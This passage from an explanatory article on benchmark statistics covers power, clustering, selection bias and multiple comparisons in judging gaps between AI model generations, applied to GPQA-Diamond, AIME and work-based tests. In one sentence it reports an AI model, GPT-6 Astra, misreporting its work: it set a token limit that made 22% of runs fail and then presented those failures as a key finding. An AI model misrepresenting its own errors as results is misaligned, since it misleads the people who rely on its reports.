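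Under the original assumptions, detecting a two-point gap at 95% takes about 930 questions with one run per model, or 31 years of AIME questions. With 16 runs per model, it takes about 230 questions, or eight years' worth.

Evaluators who care only about the benchmark's own questions can leave out ω² and keep adding runs until the answer-sampling noise is small enough. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that if an AI agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a two-point gap takes nine runs of each agent for 80% power and 15 for 95% power. The number of runs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a model whose AIME score varies as much as o3-mini's, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, would need 95 runs for 80% power.

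Even large benchmarks often lack the power to rank neighbouring models. Kotawala counts a gap as resolved if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a gap of that size with 80% power, which means the gap must be at least 2.8 paired standard errors. Among 40 comparisons of open models, all seven gaps of two points or less were unresolved, and all 23 gaps above five points were resolved. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were unresolved.

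This is a stricter standard than significance. If the true gap were 1.96 standard errors, repeating the test on new questions would give a significant result only about half the time.

### Questions that are related to each other

Related questions, such as several about one text, form a cluster, and they also weaken the evidence from a paired comparison. If a newer model gains six questions that are variants of two problems, the evidence is closer to two coin tosses than six, and p rises from 0.031 to 0.5.

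Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. The evaluator sums the deviations dᵢ − D within each cluster, squares each sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. Deviations in the same direction add up before they are squared, so a cluster whose questions all favour one model adds much more to the standard error than the same number of unrelated questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for clustering increased the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34.

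Accounting for clustering can leave even a large gap unresolved. The fourth and fifth models in Kotawala's MMLU-Pro comparison were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would have been enough to resolve. But much of the gap came from particular subjects. When Kotawala treated the test's 14 subjects as clusters, the number of questions needed rose to 13,621, more than the benchmark has. The number of unresolved gaps in the comparison rose from four to six out of nine.

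Whether to treat subjects as clusters depends on which population of questions the test is meant to represent. If new questions would come from the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, the mix of subjects is fixed and the correction is too large. The correction makes more sense if those subjects represent academic knowledge in general. Kotawala presents the result as a sensitivity check, and other ways of grouping the questions left between five and nine gaps unresolved.

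GPQA-Diamond has only three broad subjects, far too few for a clustered standard error to be reliable. Comparing the models within each subject is still useful. Keller and colleagues found that the chemistry questions were particularly difficult for the 22 models they tested, so a newer model could gain most of its points there. If, in the 4-to-8 example, all eight of the newer model's wins were in chemistry and all four of the older model's were in physics, the total would not show the gain in chemistry or the possible loss in physics.

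A test of the eight chemistry questions alone gives p = 2/256, or 0.008. But an evaluator who looks at three subjects and reports the most striking result has had three chances to get a low p-value by luck.

### Picking the best of many results

The best of ten runs of the same model scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. That is 7.5 points for o3-mini on AIME 2025, and 1.7 points for a model that scores about 95% on GPQA-Diamond, where the standard deviation of a single run is roughly 1.1 points. A developer who compared the best of ten new runs with a single old run could therefore announce an improvement even if the new model were no better.

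The same bias arises when a developer saves several checkpoints (copies of a model from different stages of training) and releases the one with the highest score. If ten checkpoints are equally good, the winner's score will again be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Rerunning the winner on the same questions removes the part of this bias that comes from lucky answers. The winner may also happen to suit these particular questions, and correcting for that requires new questions, such as the next year's AIME.

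Choosing among benchmarks creates false positives in a similar way. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one and the developer compares them on ten independent benchmarks. If each test has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the new model's favour, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. Readers who see only a benchmark with a significant result can't tell that the developer ran nine others.

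The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For ten comparisons, p must be below 0.005, which raises the smallest gap that can be significant in the exact test from six questions to nine. Nine questions are 30 points on AIME or 4.5 points on GPQA-Diamond. In Kotawala's set of 40 comparisons, the correction multiplied the number of questions needed by 2.11 and raised the number of unresolved gaps from 11 to 14.

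The number of comparisons grows quickly as models are added to a leaderboard. Ten models form 45 pairs. An evaluator who tests only one pair, chosen before seeing any results, doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons.

Reporting only significant gaps also exaggerates their size. With single runs of GPQA-Diamond, a measured gap must be at least 3 points to be significant under the exact test. If the true gap is 2 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by at least 50%.

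### When the gap is not significant

A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equal. In the 4-to-8 example, the 95% interval for the gap is 2.0 ± 3.4 points, so the newer model could be anywhere from 1.4 points worse to 5.4 points better. A 5.4-point gain would eliminate more than three-quarters of the older model's errors.

The p-value of 0.39 is calculated on the assumption that the models are equal, so it is not the probability that they are. A simple Bayesian calculation comes closer to what most readers want to know. If every possible share of discordant questions in the newer model's favour was equally likely beforehand, a split of 4 to 8 gives an 87% probability that the newer model is better. This is weak evidence of an improvement and does not suggest that the models are equal.

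Because the test has low power, a real improvement often fails to reach significance. With single runs at about 95% on GPQA-Diamond and a paired standard error of 1.5 points, a true two-point gain has only about a 25% chance of being significant.

To show that two models are practically equal, an evaluator has to choose in advance a gap too small to matter and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. If the limit is two points in either direction, a single run of each model gives a 95% interval of about ±3.0 points, which is too wide even if the scores are identical. Under the assumptions used for the power table, 16 runs would narrow the interval to ±1.5 points, which would fit if the measured gap were less than half a point.

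## Deciding whether a gap between model generations is meaningful

When a model outscores its predecessor, there are three separate questions: whether the gain is more than noise, whether it is large enough to matter, and whether it reflects ability beyond this one test. On a test with 20,000 questions, a half-point gain may be more than noise but too small for any user to notice. A ten-point gain on AIME may be large and more than noise, but if it comes from memorised problems, it won't carry over to new ones.

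### The latest scores

Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra first on GPQA-Diamond, with 96.3% at the "xhigh" effort setting and 96.1% at "max". Gemini 3.8 Flash follows with 95.3%. Neither a single run of 198 questions nor an average of two runs can produce any of these scores, so the firm must have averaged at least three runs.

The two GPT-6 Astra scores differ by less than half a question. Gemini 3.8 Flash is two questions behind. If we assume three runs per model and the same mix of noise as in the earlier power table, the 95% interval for that gap is 1.0 ± 1.9 points, so GPT-6 Astra could be almost three points better than Gemini 3.8 Flash or almost one point worse.

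A comparison between OpenAI's generations is even less certain because the scores come from different testers. Vals AI measured 95.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, a gap of 1.1 points. But the two firms' scores for the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, differed by 0.9 points (94.4% and 95.3%), so the difference between testers could account for most of the apparent gain.

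On Vals AI's final AIME list, from April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 98.1%, and GPT-5.2 and Meta's Muse Spark each scored 96.9%. Vals AI ran each model eight times on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, so Gemini's lead is six correct answers out of 480. GPT-5.4 got one fewer answer right than its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis used only the 2025 problems. Neither firm lists scores for AIME 2026, the edition these models are least likely to have seen in training.

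### Close exam scores and wide gaps at work

GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on GPQA-Diamond, so no model can beat it there by more than 3.7 points. Other tests leave far more room for improvement. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model also took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75, an improvement that accuracy scores don't measure.

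The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects that clients paid people to do. An AI agent's score is the share of projects on which judges rate its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

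That 20-point gap is about 49 projects. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% interval is roughly ±8 points, and it would widen only to about ±10 if the models had succeeded on entirely different projects. The choice of projects therefore can't explain the lead. However, the figures come from the winning model's developer, so an independent test would make them more convincing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points behind Fable 5.2.

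The meaning of the scores comes from an earlier round, in which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) graded each piece of work by the criteria they would use to judge a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The model has to find the relevant context, use tools and decide what matters. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, for example, it set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An AIME problem can't reveal this kind of mistake, because it supplies all the necessary information and the answer is a single number.

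The scoring rule also affects whether a gain is visible. None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task, so a pass-or-fail score would have given them all zero. The 17-point gap appears only because the graders gave partial credit. But partial credit is hard to interpret because a model may get it on the easier points, and Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% still means a failed task.

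These tests are also small. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October round had 11 tasks. Suppose the November round also had 11, and the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. The 95% interval for a 17-point gap would then be about 17 ± 13 points, which excludes zero. If the standard deviation were 30 points, the interval would be about 17 ± 20 points, and the lead could be due to chance.

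Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. This keeps the test difficult but makes scores from different rounds harder to compare. If a model averages 65% on 11 tasks, adding one task on which it scores 100% raises its average to 68%.

A model that leads on one set of work tasks may not lead on another. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, while Hong's results put Fable 5.2 well ahead. Both rankings may be right, because the tasks differ and Kan and colleagues also consider GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering.

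Realistic tasks don't reduce statistical noise either. GDPx is about as large as GPQA-Diamond, and a model that passed half of its 206 tasks would have a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 1.5 for a model that scored 95% on GPQA-Diamond. Work-based tests can still separate models better because the gaps between scores are wider. The top six entries on the index in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* come from six developers and range from 54.9% to 68.9%. On the firm's GPQA-Diamond list, the best models from the top six developers are within 2.5 points of each other.

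### Retired benchmarks and their replacements

Vals AI stopped running AIME and GPQA-Diamond on new models because scores had saturated. In its last GPQA-Diamond ranking, from September 2026, a model released in February was still first, so a reader might conclude that progress had stopped for half a year. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2025 under "legacy evaluations", along with MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro.

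In May 2026, Epoch AI recommended that replacements for such tests give up at least one of the four features of the classic reasoning benchmark. Such a benchmark uses only text, its tasks are short, its answers are easy to grade, and human experts outperform AI on it.

| Feature given up | Example |
|---|---|
| Text only | Matching labelled furniture parts to the steps of an instruction manual, where top models scored about 40% |
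| Short tasks | Playing a long series of card games, or writing a C compiler as good as those in common use |
| Easy grading | Entering work in contests or journals where people already judge each other |
| Expert superiority | Attempting mathematical problems that nobody has solved |

Each option takes more time and money than writing exam questions. Epoch AI still sees a use for reasoning tests, because one can't tell from a model's failure on a long practical task whether faulty reasoning caused it.

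Harder questions alone may not separate models for long. According to the newsletter Latent Space, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

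Another option is to count a task as solved only if the model solves it in every run. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models three times on each of 161 tasks about scientific images. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 64%, which matches the 103 tasks it solved in all three runs. Under such a rule, a model that solves every task 90% of the time would score 0.9³, or 73%, and one that solves every task 99% of the time would score 97%, so a nine-point difference in pass@1 becomes 24 points. The rule is useful when people need a model to be right every time, but it can still produce near-ties, as GPT-6 Astra is only two tasks behind Gemini 4 Carbon.

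New benchmarks also need checking for errors. When Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it rated one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

### Small sets of very hard problems

Many replacement tests have fewer questions than GPQA-Diamond. The index that Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt in October includes 70 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science and 40 questions from CritPt, a test of research-level physics. One could argue that the difficulty of such tests makes up for having few questions, because no model solves hard problems by luck.

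Wang accepts this for one extreme case. If a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object that the sample size was one. But the success would be informative because it was so unlikely. The model would most likely fail, and we would learn almost nothing from that.

In information theory, an outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a fair coin toss carries one bit. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure 0.014, for a probability-weighted average of 0.08 bits. About 12 such problems therefore provide as much information, on average, as one problem that the model solves half the time.

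Wang argues that the usual statistics apply again once models solve some of the problems. Suppose an older model solves three of ten hard problems, and its successor solves the same three and two more. The exact test on the two questions where the models differ gives p = 0.5, however hard those questions were.

The single solved problem is still strong evidence that the new model is much better at such problems. Suppose an old-generation model has a 0.1% chance of solving a given open problem, and a much better model would have a 20% chance. A success is then 200 times as likely from the better model as from the old one, while a failure is only 1.25 times as likely from the old model as from the better one. If nobody had found the solution before, it can't have been in the training data, and experts can study how the model reached it.

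The number of attempts matters, though. With a 0.1% chance on each of 1,000 open problems, a model has a 63% chance of solving at least one. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes before release. To compare that result with an earlier model's record, a reader would need to know how many problems each model tried and how much help it had. Solving an open problem can prove that a model is capable of something new without showing how much better it is than its predecessor.

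Wang suggests that smaller, harder tests should collect more information from each question than whether the answer was right. A human interviewer also learns from how a candidate works through a problem. Hong and colleagues do some of this by giving partial credit, and Epoch AI treats each of its open mathematics problems as a case study as well as a test.

### Capability indices

A capability index combines many benchmarks so that a saturated one no longer limits the comparison. The simplest kind is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally in its index. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra had 57.

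Such a lead can easily be noise. If a model solves half the tasks in a single run, the index's three smallest science and coding tests alone give its total a standard error of about 1.3 points. The choice of tests matters even more. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

The Epoch Capabilities Index works differently. It applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each model m has an ability θₘ, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a steepness a_b. The expected score is

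S = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b(θₘ − D_b)))

Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks' difficulties. Suppose two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both have a steepness of 1. An old model has been tested only on the easy one, a new model only on the hard one, and a third model on both.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability relative to the easy benchmark's difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
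| Old | 73% | | 1 |
| Linking | 95.3% | 12% | 3 |
| New | | 50% | 5 |

The linking model's ability is three units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard benchmark's, so the benchmarks are five units apart. The old model is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty, and the new model is level with the hard benchmark's. The new model is therefore four units above the old one, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

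The link is sensitive to errors near the top of the scale. The gap between the old and new models would be 3.6 units instead of 4 if the linking model's true score on the easy benchmark were two points lower, and 4.6 if it were two points higher. A few flawed questions or lucky answers on a saturated test can therefore distort a comparison made on other tests. An index with many overlapping benchmarks reduces this problem because it doesn't depend on any one link.

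The formula also assumes that a single ability explains performance on every benchmark. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports results that don't fit that assumption.

| Model | Overall index | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | | 167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | | |

GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trails it by three in software engineering, so the overall score would mislead a programmer choosing between them. The scores also change over time. Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, two points more than Lee does, presumably because Epoch AI had added new results and recalculated the index. That change is as large as GPT-6 Astra's lead in Lee's comparison.

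An index is still better evidence of general progress than one near-saturated test. GPT-6 Astra is probably a real improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, given its four-point lead and its gain on OSWorld 2.0, but GPQA-Diamond alone could not have shown this.

### A procedure for judging a gap

An evaluator should choose a margin, the smallest gap that would change a decision, before looking at the scores, because someone who chooses it afterwards can often pick one that gives the verdict they want. Suppose a company uses a model for 10,000 answers a month and its questions resemble the benchmark's. A two-point gain saves it 200 corrections a month. If switching models costs as much as those 200 corrections, the margin is two points.

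The comparison then has seven steps:

1. Run both models on the same questions with the same tools and marking rules. Choose comparable effort settings, and make sure that token limits don't cut off either model's answers.
2. Record the result for every question over repeated runs, ideally about 16 per model.
3. Average each model's results on each question, subtract one from the other, and calculate a paired 95% interval for the gap.
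4. Compare the interval with the margin.
5. Find out which questions produced the gain, by difficulty and by subject.
6. Ask experts to check the questions that both models missed and those that only one of them solved. Remove the flawed ones and recalculate the interval.
7. Look for the same gain on independent tests, preferably ones with new or private questions.

The interval leads to one of three verdicts.

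| 95% interval for the gap | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely above the margin | Supported gain |
| Entirely within the margin in both directions | No difference larger than the margin |
| Anything else | Undetermined |

With a margin of two points, an interval from 0.2 to 0.8 points falls in the middle row, meaning the gain is real but too small to matter. An interval from −1 to 5 points leaves the result undetermined, because it is compatible with both a slight loss and a gain well above the margin. If the whole interval lies below −2 points, the evidence supports the older model.

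Step 5 can show whether the successor has become more reliable on questions its predecessor sometimes solved or has begun to solve ones it never could. An evaluator should estimate which questions are hard from other models or separate runs, not from the runs that produced the gap. Suppose two equally good models each solve ten questions half the time. If the older one fails five, the newer one will solve two or three of those five by luck, which looks like progress on hard questions. Wang also warns that when answers vary a lot from run to run, a few questions can't give a reliable signal.

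Step 7 is needed because even a narrow interval covers only questions like those in the benchmark.

### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro

On Vals AI's GPQA-Diamond list, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scored 91.67%, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026), scored 95.45%. We can use the two-point margin from the company example.

The test conditions look well matched. Vals AI tested both models on the same questions with the same two prompts, one of which includes five worked examples. The newer model used 7,690 tokens per question and the older one used 8,370, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain. The scores correspond to 378 and 363 correct answers out of 396, which suggests one run with each prompt.

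The list gives only totals, so the paired interval has to be estimated. If question sampling again contributes a fifth of the variance in a single-run comparison, the standard error with two runs per model is 1.35 points. The gap is 3.8 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 6.4. The interval excludes zero, so the gain is probably real, but it extends below two points, so whether the gain is meaningful is undetermined.

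More runs might settle whether the gain is real. If the gap stayed at 3.8 points over 16 runs per model, the interval would narrow to between 2.1 and 5.5, and the verdict would be a supported gain. If question sampling contributed half the variance, the same 16 runs would give a wider interval, from 1.3 to 6.3. Question-level results would show how much of the variance comes from question sampling.

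They would also show which questions the newer model gained. Removing flawed questions that both models always missed would hardly change the gap. But if the newer model had matched two wrong official answers that the older one missed, removing those two questions would reduce the gap to 2.8 points. The gap may also be slightly inflated because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops a list of 138 entries, and the highest score on a long list is usually partly due to luck.

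Independent evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. On Vals AI's AIME test, the newer model gained about 1.4 points, with an estimated interval of ±2.2. The problems date from 2024 and 2025, so both models' training data may include them. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart described Gemini 4 Argon as the closest Gemini had come to the frontier since February, when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came out. This suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also did well on other benchmarks.

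The same calculation gives similar verdicts for other models on the list.

| Comparison | Gap | Estimated 95% interval | Verdict with a two-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 3.8 points | 0.3 to 7.3 | Undetermined |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 0.5 points | −2.7 to 3.8 | Undetermined |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 2.3 points | −0.8 to 5.3 | Undetermined |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to 5 | 1.0 points | −1.8 to 3.8 | Undetermined |
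| Claude Opus 4.5 to 5 | 7.6 points | 4.3 to 10.9 | Supported gain |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.0 points | −3.0 to 3.0 | Undetermined |

None of the four steps from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5 is a supported gain by itself, but the total gain across all four is. Comparing models several releases apart is therefore an easy way to detect progress that is uncertain from a single step.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have identical scores, but ruling out a difference of more than two points between them would take about 12 runs of each model, even if the measured gap stayed at zero.
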